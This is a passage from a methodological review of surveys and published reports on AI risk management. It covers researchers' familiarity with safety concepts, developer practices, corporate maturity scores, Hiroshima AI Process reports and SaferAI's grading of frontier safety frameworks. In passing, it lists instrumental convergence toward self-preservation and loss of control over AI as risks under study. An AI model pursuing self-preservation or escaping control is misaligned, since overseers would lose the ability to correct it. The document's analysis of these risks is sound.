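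The evidence on how well staff at AI labs know their employers' procedures is so far only anecdotal. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* draws on interviews with current and former insiders at frontier companies, and reports that many employees don't know, understand or trust the internal systems for reporting concerns. It is a campaign document, and this finding supports its campaign. Reporting channels are also only one part of governance, so an engineer who doesn't know where to report a concern may still know the company's capability thresholds well.

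The literature on people who work with AI in industry is much larger, but most of the studies use interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. It concludes that practitioners' awareness of responsible AI has grown, but it excludes studies that covered only academic researchers.

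Measuring such a change would require asking researchers the same questions more than once, which is rare in this field. *Surveys Considered Harmful? (2024)*, a review of how people use surveys in AI research, found only one paper that reported several rounds of the same survey. So nobody can say whether more researchers would recognise the NIST framework today than in spring 2023. The review also found that 38 papers, most of those it covered, reported no testing of their materials before collecting data.

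### Familiarity with ideas from safety research

AI researchers may know a lot about how AI systems could go wrong even if they have never heard of ISO 31000. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure this knowledge by asking experts how well they knew certain ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

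They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning on a five-point scale, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". The safety ideas were:

- the AI alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people
- instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is
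- coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

A third of the experts had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, 63% for instrumental convergence and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition. Among academics, the share for instrumental convergence was 70%.

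According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had at most heard of it, so the remaining 16% must have known it a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and probably more, because Field groups those who had only heard of it with those who never had. Quoting the abstract's figure makes AI researchers seem less familiar with the idea than they said they were.

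Many of the experts were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from machine learning. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data. The figure was 26% among academics, who knew this term much better than most of the safety terms. Empirical risk minimisation has nothing to do with managing risk, but it shares the abbreviation ERM with enterprise risk management. A survey that asked machine learning engineers whether they knew "ERM" would therefore probably overstate their awareness of enterprise risk management.

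Field listed only real concepts, so there is no way to estimate how much respondents overstated their familiarity, and the response rate of about 10% leaves plenty of room for non-response bias. The list also leans towards theory. Someone who secures model files or runs red-teaming exercises needs to know about scalable oversight more than about coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 idea that would rarely appear in a risk register. Low familiarity with these terms is therefore weak evidence that a researcher can't manage risk.

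In the survey, respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more worried about AI risk. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, although the correlation was weak (−.23) and accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

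Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would also produce a correlation between knowing the research and being worried. The handful of safety researchers in the sample would strengthen that correlation, since they tended to be both well read and worried.

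In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each expert one of four short texts and asked about their beliefs before and after reading it. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, which is some evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity drives scepticism, but one short text conveys little knowledge. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

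The experts' general statements of concern are hard to interpret. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If these percentages refer to the same people, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, but the overlap suggests that agreeing that researchers "should be concerned" is only a weak statement of concern.

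### What researchers worry about

The largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked mainly about their attitudes. The team, from University College London, listed 165,226 people who had written AI papers between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team published the results in March 2026. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey, but they analysed answers from only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

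Of these researchers, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 71% had doctorates. The survey was available only in English. The authors assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. This could skew the results considerably, because more than 95% of the invited researchers are missing from the analysis.

In the best-known results, which are easy to misread, 87% of the researchers thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, and only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

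The 87% includes both people who think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks and people who think the two are about equal. Someone who considers AI both very dangerous and very useful could belong to either group. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey in which Luye Bao and colleagues classed 41% of 2,352 AI scientists as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. A researcher who thinks the benefits are worth the risks may still want those risks managed very carefully.

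The 3% comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. Existential risk was at 3.4%.

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, cautions that the 3% for existential risk leaves out related concerns. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam points out that a larger group, 4%, worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The development of superintelligent or sentient systems had 2% and human disempowerment 1%. Adding these to existential risk gives at most about 10%, since some answers may have belonged to more than one category, which is still a minority but about three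 times the original 3%.

Asking people only for their greatest worry also hides their other worries. In 2023, another survey asked 2,778 AI researchers to estimate the probability of various outcomes, and Field reports that roughly 40% gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance. The UCL team criticises that survey for treating researchers as forecasters and hiding their uncertainty. The two results are still compatible, because someone can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and worry most about losing their job next year.

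None of this measures whether researchers can manage the risks they worry about. One typical answer in the misuse category described AI as "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands". A risk officer could do little with that answer because it doesn't identify the misuser, the method or the victim. Karanam found that few of the people who worried about misuse gave specific cases. These researchers were asked for only one worry, though, and some could no doubt have written a detailed scenario on request.

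The answers give some indication of where researchers think risk comes from. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after a system has left the laboratory. A researcher who thinks the danger lies mainly in what users do may see little reason to assess risks before a training run. However, two thirds thought the makers of an AI system should be accountable for what it does once people use it. That is encouraging, but it is a view about responsibility in general, and respondents did not have to say what they had done about the risks of their own work.

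The answers are also more than two years old. Field warns that survey results from a few years ago may no longer hold because AI and opinions about it change quickly, and notes that the release of ChatGPT noticeably changed how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI.

### Concern and practice among downstream developers

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked people who build software on pre-trained models (models someone else has already trained) what they do in practice.

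The researchers interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each. They found 13 of them by contacting 667 people through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the other five through their own contacts. They then recruited 128 people for a survey through Prolific, an online service that pays participants, and removed 42 who lacked relevant experience or could not convincingly describe a project. Nearly half of the remaining 86 had only one or two years of experience in deep learning.

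Gao and colleagues conclude that developers are generally well aware of safety concerns but that their practices are often inadequate, especially when they prepare a project and choose a model. The evidence for high awareness is mainly survey respondents' ratings of importance. For example, 97% rated it very or extremely important to check fine-tuning data (data used to further train a model for a task) for biased, inappropriate or private content. Average ratings for eight concerns ranged from 4.21 to 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 5.

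These ratings may reflect the question more than the respondents' views, since hardly anyone will call a danger unimportant once a researcher has described it and asked how important it is. The interviews are a better measure of what developers think of unprompted, and only seven of the 18 interviewees (39%) brought up risks in fine-tuning data. The most common concern was harmful, biased or inappropriate output, raised by 13. Only five mentioned malicious use, the top worry in the UCL survey. The interviewees and the survey respondents were different people, but the drop from 97% of respondents to 39% of interviewees resembles the difference between recognising a framework on a list and recalling one from memory.

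Survey respondents rated their practices from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"). Average scores ranged from 2.86 for collecting users' feedback on safety to 3.25 for ensuring data quality. A rough comparison with the concern scores sets the lowest answer on each scale to 0% and the highest to 100%. Concerns then score between 80% and 89%, and practices between 62% and 75%. Practice lags modestly behind concern, but the labels on the two scales differ too much for the exact size of the gap to be meaningful.

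The evidence that developers neglect the early stages of a project is weaker than the survey might suggest, because it comes from the interviews with 18 developers. Only three of them mentioned examining what a dataset contains, five mentioned looking into a model's background, and three mentioned working out what would be sensitive for the software's users. The survey left out all three practices because the researchers, to keep it short, included only those that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. Developers who did not mention a practice in an hour-long interview may still do it.

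The interviews are stronger evidence that practice varies widely. One developer's company requires staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while another's team has a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data stay in the office. One developer tested a language model by picking some questions at random and checking whether the answers were safe. Others evaluated live data with both automatic measures and human review.

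Some of this variation arises because the developers have rules they can't interpret. In the survey, 79% agreed that interpreting safety policies was a challenge. One interviewee's employer prohibits untrusted third-party software libraries but doesn't clearly define "untrusted", so the team sometimes has to decide for itself. A survey that asked only about awareness would count that interviewee as knowing the rule.

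Gao and colleagues also compared the developers' concerns with actual failures. Two of the researchers sorted each of the 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI, under the same eight concerns. An incident could fall under several.

| Concern | Average importance (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data | 4.56 | 7.6% |
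| Data leaks and privacy breaches from the model | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Content of pre-training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Data management | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Reliability and robustness | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The two rankings are roughly opposite, with a rank correlation of about −.7. Developers gave their lowest rating to irresponsible or unintended use, such as laying off employees on an AI system's recommendation without human review, yet such use was involved in almost a third of the incidents.

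These findings do not show that developers worry about the wrong things. The database records harms that people outside the company can see, so according to the paper it contains few failures of data. If biased training data causes a hiring tool to reject women, a user will report the biased output, but the flaw in the data may never be discovered. The importance ratings are also so close together that small changes could reorder them. Finally, the incidents involve AI systems of all kinds, including self-driving cars that ran red lights, and the developers in the study did not necessarily build those systems.

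The result for unintended use is harder to dismiss. It was one of the less common concerns in the interviews and the lowest-rated in the survey, but 15% of the incidents combined it with an unreliable model. To prevent such incidents, a developer has to think about who will use the software, and for what, before building it. NIST places this work under Map, and only three of the 18 interviewees mentioned anything like it.

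The five surveys differ in what they measured:

| Survey | Who answered | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bano and colleagues | People at one research organisation; published in 2023 | Awareness of AI ethics frameworks and of ethical risks |
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 experts, April–May 2023 | Opinions on what AI companies should do; awareness of risk frameworks only indirectly |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 researchers, June–July 2024 | Worry about AI and views of its benefits |
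| Field | 111 experts; published in 2025 | Self-rated familiarity with safety concepts, and worry about AI |
| Gao and colleagues | 18 developers in interviews and 86 in a survey; published in 2025 | Concern about safety and self-reported safety practices, but not use of a named framework |

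## What organisations report about their own risk management

Surveys of individual researchers provide little information about how a whole company manages risk. Executives can describe policies, committees and budgets that most of their staff have never heard of, but they have more reason to make those arrangements sound good.

### A survey of 1,000 large companies

Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2025) surveyed executives at 1,000 companies in 19 industries for *Responsible AI in the Global Context* and gave each company two maturity scores. The researchers work at Stanford University and Accenture, a consulting firm that helped to fund the study and collect the data. Accenture sells advice on responsible AI, so, like BCG, it had a commercial interest in finding that companies need help.

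An outside firm recruited the executives in February and March 2024, through LinkedIn and other channels, and rewarded them for taking part. They included board members, chief executives, chief risk officers and heads of AI engineering. Each company had at least $500 million in annual revenue, which rules out most start-ups and all university groups. The researchers also excluded executives with no insight into their company's decisions on responsible AI, and companies that neither saw any AI risks nor expected any AI regulation, which probably removed some of the least mature companies. The answers are nearly three years old, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a description of companies today.

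### How the scoring works

The organisational score measures how developed a company's policies, roles and processes are. The operational score reflects how many risk measures the company has in place on its AI systems. Both run from 0 to 100 and use the same five levels.

| Level | Score | Organisational maturity | Companies | Operational maturity | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0–12.5 | Little awareness, no plans or processes | 0.0% | No measures against the risks it has identified | 9.3% |
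| Assessing | 12.5–37.5 | Sees the need and is weighing its options | 2.7% | Few or no formal measures | 43.3% |
| Determined | 37.5–62.5 | Has the foundations of governance | 25.0% | A few measures fully in place, most of them improvised or just starting | 40.6% |
| Managed | 62.5–87.5 | Has comprehensive processes and is spreading them across the company | 63.4% | A wide range of measures fully in place on all relevant systems | 6.0% |
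| Optimized | 87.5–100 | Has an established approach that looks ahead | 8.9% | Comprehensive measures fully in place, with constant checks for new risks | 0.8% |

For the organisational score, the executive chooses one of five descriptions on each of eight topics, such as risk identification, monitoring and staff training. The descriptions are worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and the score is the average. For risk management frameworks, a company gets 0 for having none, 25 for using its general framework for AI, 50 for checking that framework for gaps, 75 for defining or rolling out one made for responsible AI, and 100 for having such a framework in full operation with staff to keep it up to date.

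For the operational score, the executive first ticks which of 13 risk types are relevant to the company. Eight of these, including reliability, security and fairness, each come with a list of four to seven measures. The executive rates each measure on a five-step scale: not applied, under assessment, used ad hoc, rolling out, or fully operationalised. A fully operationalised measure scores 100 points and anything less scores 0. The operational score is the average across the measures for only the risks that the executive ticked.

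Suppose an insurance company chooses the 75-point description on five of the eight organisational topics and the 50-point description on the other three. Its organisational score is (5 × 75 + 3 × 50)/8 = 65.6, which is rated Managed. It then ticks reliability, transparency, security and fairness, which together have 20 measures. It has fully implemented six of these, none of them for fairness, so its operational score is 100 × 6/20 = 30. This is rated Assessing, and would be even if the company were halfway through implementing the other 14.

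If the same company had not ticked fairness, the calculation would have excluded the five fairness measures. Its score would then have been 6/15, or 40, and it would have moved up to Determined with no change in its practices.

### The gap between plans and practice

Almost three quarters of the companies were at Managed or Optimized on the organisational score. On the operational score, however, 84% were at Assessing or Determined, and 7% had no relevant measure fully in place. About 9% reached the top organisational level and 0.8% the top operational level, but none reached both. Reuel and colleagues interpret this as a gap between planning and execution, and warn that companies may appear better prepared than they are.

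They may well be right, and Fifth Quadrant found something similar in Australia. But the scoring rules exaggerate the gap. A company that is rolling out a risk management framework gets 75 points, while one that is rolling out red teaming gets none.

The paper gives the full range of answers for 12 of the operational measures, so readers can check how much the difference in scoring matters for these. Six concern data quality and six concern misuse and overreliance by users. For each measure, between 74% and 85% of the executives chose one of the two highest answers, "rolling out" or "fully operationalized". If the five answers had been worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, as on the organisational side, the averages for these measures would have ranged from about 77 to 83, compared with an average organisational score of about 70. The gap therefore disappears for these 12 measures under equal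 scoring. For most of the others, the paper gives only the "fully operationalized" share, so nobody outside the project can repeat the calculation for the whole score.

The strict rule is reasonable because a safety filter on half of a company's models does not protect users of the other half. But part of the difference between a strict score and a lenient one comes from the scoring rules rather than the companies.

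Even the strict score depends on what executives report. The questionnaire defines a fully operationalised measure as one that the company requires for all its relevant systems, and an executive can truthfully report such a requirement without knowing whether engineers meet it. Some of the other answers are hard to take at face value. 79% of respondents said that their chief executive or board took full responsibility for responsible AI and led the work, and none of the 1,000 said that the chief executive or board had no active involvement. Some respondents were themselves chief executives or board members, so they were rating their own involvement. The researchers promised confidentiality to reduce socially desirable answers, but they still list such answers among the study's limitations.

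Of the executives, 48% said that their company had a fully operational, structured approach to identifying AI risks, and another 43% said that theirs had defined one or was rolling it out. These figures are probably too high, but they come closer than the overall scores to measuring risk management itself.

### Does naming more risks lower the score?

Reuel and colleagues found that companies' operational scores were about 0.65 points lower for each additional risk they named. They suggest that managing many risks at once is complicated and expensive. But a score can also fall without any difference in practices. The insurance company in the example lost ten points by naming fairness as a risk, although its practices were the same either way.

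This would happen across the whole sample only if the extra risks that some companies name had weaker measures, and there is some sign that they do. Of the companies that named security, 37% had the average security measure fully in place. Far fewer companies named accountability, and only 27% of them had the average accountability measure in place. A company with typical results on both would score about 37 if it named only security and about 32 if it named both. The pattern is uneven, though, because measures for environmental risks did slightly better than those for reliability, which more companies named.

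The organisational score is a better test, because every company answers the same questions whichever risks it ticks. The number of risks made no detectable difference to that score. This is consistent with the scoring rule causing the lower operational scores, but doesn't prove it, since extra risks could slow down engineers without affecting policies. To settle the question, the researchers would have to score every company on the same list of measures. In any case, the number of risks accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in operational scores.

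More seriously, the rule can reward companies for overlooking risks. Only 45% of the companies ticked reliability risks, which the questionnaire illustrates with output errors, hallucinations and model failure. It is hard to believe that these were irrelevant to the other 55%. A company that has not noticed its chatbot's false answers skips all the questions about reliability. It may therefore outscore a competitor that has noticed the same problem and is halfway through fixing it, even though the competitor is managing the risk better.

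Reuel and colleagues also report that companies more exposed to AI regulation had lower scores of both kinds, but they seem to have read this result backwards. The question offered five answers: already subject to regulation, within three years, within five years, no, and unsure. If the researchers numbered these from 1 to 5 in that order, the average answer was about 2.3. Their fitted line for organisational maturity then gives a score of 74.9 − 2.13 × 2.3 = 70, which matches the average implied by their other results. The reverse numbering would give about 67, which does not.

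The answers are numbered from 1 to 5, and a higher number generally means less exposure to regulation, so the negative slope means that companies already under regulation scored higher. Companies that answered "already" were six or seven points above those that answered "no" on each score. This reading also fits better with the researchers' suggestion that health care and life sciences score well partly because of regulation. Regulation may have improved these companies, or it may simply apply to industries that already had large compliance departments.

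### Companies that build AI and companies that only use it

According to Reuel and colleagues, 88% of the companies agreed that the developers of foundation models, rather than the organisations using them, "will be responsible for the mitigation of all associated risks" of generative AI. Foundation models are the large general models on which other products are built. The executives who responded could have agreed because this seemed fair or because it seemed likely to become law. In the same set of questions, 72% said that employees and end users would play a pivotal role in finding and reducing risks, so many respondents did not think that developers could do everything.

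Whether suppliers deal with the risks matters a great deal if most customers expect them to. The questionnaire included a question on whether each company built its own AI models, resold other firms' models or only used them, but the paper does not compare the risk management maturity of these groups.

The closest available comparison between AI developers and users is by industry. In high tech, 12% of companies reached one of the two highest operational levels, as did 15% in software and platforms, compared with 7% of all companies. Together, the two industries' percentages represent only 14 companies out of about 100. Banking did better than either, at 17%, and 11% of software companies were at the lowest level, slightly above average. Many high-tech companies also build no AI models, while some banks do. The survey is therefore at most weak evidence that developers are more mature than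 users, and it can't show anything about frontier laboratories, which would make up only a handful of the 1,000 companies if they took part at all.

### McKinsey's maturity score

McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports less favourable results than the organisational score. McKinsey surveyed more than 750 leaders in 38 countries and scored their organisations on strategy, risk management, data and technology, and operating model. The average score was 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. About 36% of respondents were at level 2, where an organisation is still introducing practices such as key risk indicators and incident response plans.

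The technology, media and telecommunications group and the financial and professional services group had the highest industry averages, at 2.1 each. Country averages varied more, with India at 2.5 and the United States at 2.4. McKinsey suggests that this may reflect greater awareness of risk and, in the United States, uncertainty about legal liability. The differences may also reflect how generously people in different countries rate their employers, and nothing in the published summary distinguishes between these explanations.

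McKinsey's average of 2.0 is half of the maximum. It falls between the Accenture study's two averages, about 70 and 35 out of 100, but probably by coincidence, because the scales measure different things. McKinsey's summary does not explain how answers were converted into scores or give a separate average for risk management.

McKinsey also found that organisations with higher scores invested more in responsible AI, and concluded that more investment may help organisations to mature. McKinsey sells the kind of advice that such investment would pay for, and the correlation could equally arise because organisations that already take the subject seriously are more willing to spend money on it. Perhaps the more useful finding is that 51% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a leading barrier, ahead of uncertainty about regulation at 40%. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* covers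 the survey in more detail. The survey's figures, like Accenture's, come from an earlier stage of AI adoption.

### Reports that developers publish under their own names

Surveys like these keep the companies anonymous, so outsiders cannot check individual answers. Since 2025, some developers have also described their risk management publicly through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries launched in May 2023 in response to generative AI. The G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to find ways to monitor how organisations apply it. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework, a questionnaire with 39 questions in seven sections. It publishes the completed reports online.

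Eight of the questions concern identifying and evaluating risk. They ask how an organisation:

- defines and classifies AI risks, including "unreasonable" ones
- looks for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse throughout a system's life
- tests a model before it leaves development
- uses incident reports, including those from other organisations
- measures risk, and lets people report problems
- draws on independent outside experts
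- uses or helps to write technical standards
- works with others on systemic risks, which could affect society as a whole.

None of the eight directly asks for the organisation's risk tolerance, although a developer could state it when explaining which risks it considers unreasonable.

The OECD paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed reports from 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD's summary of the results, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes a wide variety of methods. Many organisations tested their systems with red teaming and AI tools, and combined numerical measures with expert judgement. Those with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.

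*広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (総務省, 2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for new participants in the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, reports that some organisations sorted risks by severity, for example into prohibited, high, medium and low, and others by type, such as privacy or misinformation. Many had set thresholds for the categories, using their own scorecards or referring to laws. Many relied on both numbers, such as bias scores and false-positive rates, and expert judgement. Most said they used incident reports. Most also valued outside expertise, but some used no outside body to assess risk.

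These answers show that the organisations know the vocabulary of risk management and will use it publicly under their own names. Naming the organisations has some value, because an employee or journalist can contradict a false statement only if they know which organisation made it. But most of the answers are not specific enough for anyone to prove them wrong.

In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described red teaming but rarely gave error rates or test results. Companies tended to write that they had policies on privacy, without explaining how they removed personal details from training data. The review attributes some of this vagueness to the questionnaire, since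 many of its questions amount to "Does your organization do X?"

### Large and small organisations

According to the OECD (2025), larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for assessing risks to society. OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early look at the first 19 reports, found that smaller organisations paid more attention to risks in their own sector. A small company that sells a tool to hospitals has good reason to concentrate on hospitals, and is not necessarily less mature for doing so.

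Bogen and colleagues found that many smaller developers wrote in detail about risk assessment and testing but said little about governance. They think these organisations may lack resources and have less mature processes, which is plausible. A developer with eight employees may also have little governance to describe, since the same person may own the risk, assess it and decide what to do. Some small firms listed many standards to look more mature than their size would suggest, and others mixed useful information with advertising.

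The frontier developers had the staff to write full answers but did not always do so. Some described their institutions and procedures at length, relied on documents they had already published, and were vague about how their policies work in practice. Others gave short answers with links. Bogen and colleagues observe that companies under the closest public scrutiny may therefore give less detail than their resources allow. The large business software companies wrote the most thorough technical reports, describing their safety teams and automated testing. Telecommunications operators and IT services firms mostly placed AI under their existing company-wide risk management and wrote less about risks specific to AI.

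It is hard to tell how much of the reported difference between large and small organisations comes from their practices. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a company with a policy department can produce a better document about the same work. Thirteen organisations described the whole company, one focused on specific models, and ten did some of both, so a reader may be comparing one company's general policy with another's treatment of a single model. Some organisations wrote as developers and others as companies that deploy AI.

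The sample is also small and unusual. Of the 24 organisations, 18 had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten, so none was the size of the forty-person team in the earlier example. The ministry's list of 25 participants in May 2026 includes a preparatory school in South Korea but not Meta or xAI. Organisations that volunteer to describe their risk management probably have more of it than those that don't. Many others may not know the framework well. About half of the 110 people who answered a survey by Bogen and colleagues were familiar with it but had no detailed knowledge of it.

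### Checks on the reports and Version 2.0

Organisations must attest that their reports are accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess or verify the content, and being on the OECD's list does not certify compliance with the code. The OECD can remove an organisation that gave false information or acted contrary to its own report, but it does not routinely check for either.

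Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because they thought it would punish honesty and discourage other developers from reporting. This concern is reasonable, since a developer that admits to having no outside audit would lose marks to one that avoids the subject. But reports that nobody verifies or compares give customers little help in choosing a supplier, and outside reviewers already rank developers' safety policies.

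The Japanese guide may make future reports even less informative. For many questions, it explains what the OECD wants to know and gives examples of what an answer might include, such as stress tests, threat modelling or rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. This will help small companies that have never filled in such a form, but it will also help companies that do none of these things write a convincing report.

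The OECD (2026) launched Version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, mainly to make reporting easier for small and medium-sized organisations. It keeps the seven sections but changes some questions, and replaces the mostly open format with a mix of selectable options and free text. It also covers newer technology such as AI agents. Respondents state whether they are model developers, application developers or deployers, and can focus on the questions relevant to their role. If enough organisations report, the OECD can compare those that build models with those that only use them, which the Accenture study did not do.

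The new form's fixed options should make answers easier to compare, but they also make it easier to claim a practice without describing it. The OECD could measure the effect by comparing the old and new reports of organisations that complete both. If a company reports many more practices in 2026 than in 2025, the new form is a more likely cause than rapid improvement.

When the new version came out, more than 50 organisations had promised to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Cohere. Anthropic and Google, which both reported under the old version, were not on that first list. The OECD's next review will draw on the reports it received by 1 September 2026.

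## How outside reviewers rate developers' published risk frameworks

Since 2024, outside groups have graded the frontier safety frameworks in which leading developers set out how they will handle severe risks, whereas nobody grades the Hiroshima reports. Because the frameworks are public, reviewers can grade a company even if it declines to answer questions, but they see only what it chose to publish.

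### What a frontier safety framework contains

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish these frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies that did so and six that did not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The frameworks have different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

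Most of the twelve frameworks cover between two and four dangers, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. For each danger, the company describes a capability threshold and the safeguards it will need once a model reaches that threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, has one threshold for models that could speed up AI research and a higher one for models that could automate it. It recommends level 3 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND for the files that contain the first kind of model, and level 4 for the second.

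A framework usually also covers when the company will test its models, who decides what to do about the results, and how the company will revise the framework. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, and the board can reverse the leaders' decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. These commitments have become the most disputed part of the frameworks.

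### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and her co-authors did the study at SaferAI, where most of the researchers who developed Campos and colleagues' four-part cycle also work. They turned that cycle into 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Within each dimension, they gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

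Each company got 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 means the framework does not mention the practice, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others checked them for consistency. The researchers published the reason and a suggested improvement for all 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

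Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, the Emirati company G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, the median. xAI and NVIDIA each scored 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

A score of 34% is low, but the criteria are very demanding. They come largely from aviation, nuclear power and finance, and one can object that these are the wrong industries to copy. An aircraft maker can estimate failure rates from decades of flights and tests, while an AI developer has to judge the danger of abilities that no model has had before.

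Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and call their benchmark aspirational. They defend it by arguing that regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also argue that AI calls for more foresight than aviation did, because aviation improved by learning from accidents and some AI accidents might be irreversible. This defence is convincing for governance, since a company can appoint a risk officer without any new science, but less so for numerical estimates of risk, which nobody yet knows how to make reliably.

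### The peer ceiling

The study also compares the frameworks with a "peer ceiling", which is the score an imaginary company would get if it matched the best framework on each criterion. This comparison does not depend on what other industries do.

A company that matched the highest score on each of the 65 criteria would score 51% overall, nearly three times the median. For example, G42 scored 90% for having a management committee on risk and 25% for having an executive risk officer, while Anthropic scored 0% and 75%. If these were the only criteria and counted equally, G42 would average 57.5% and Anthropic 37.5%, but a company that copied G42's committee and Anthropic's officer would average 82.5%.

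| Dimension | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling | Gap between median and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% | 11 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% | 33 points |

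Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap in governance is large because most companies have not adopted good practices that already exist. They suggest that the small gap in risk analysis could mean that good methods do not exist yet.

However, the figure for risk analysis looks wrong. The published ceiling of 28% is the same as OpenAI's score, which could be correct only if no company beat OpenAI on any part of that dimension, but several did. G42 scored 90% for describing how secure a model must be at each capability level, while OpenAI scored 10%. Google DeepMind scored 50% for justifying its pairs of thresholds and safeguards, while OpenAI scored 25%. By the study's definition, the ceiling must be higher than 28% for risk analysis and higher than 51% overall. Companies could therefore borrow more from each other in this dimension than the study suggests, and the evidence that methods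 are missing is weaker.

A company might also find it easier to copy another company's promise than to carry it out. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company was outside the five that the study treats as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Those companies may have better ideas, or they may promise more because their models are less likely to reach the thresholds.

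### The weakest points

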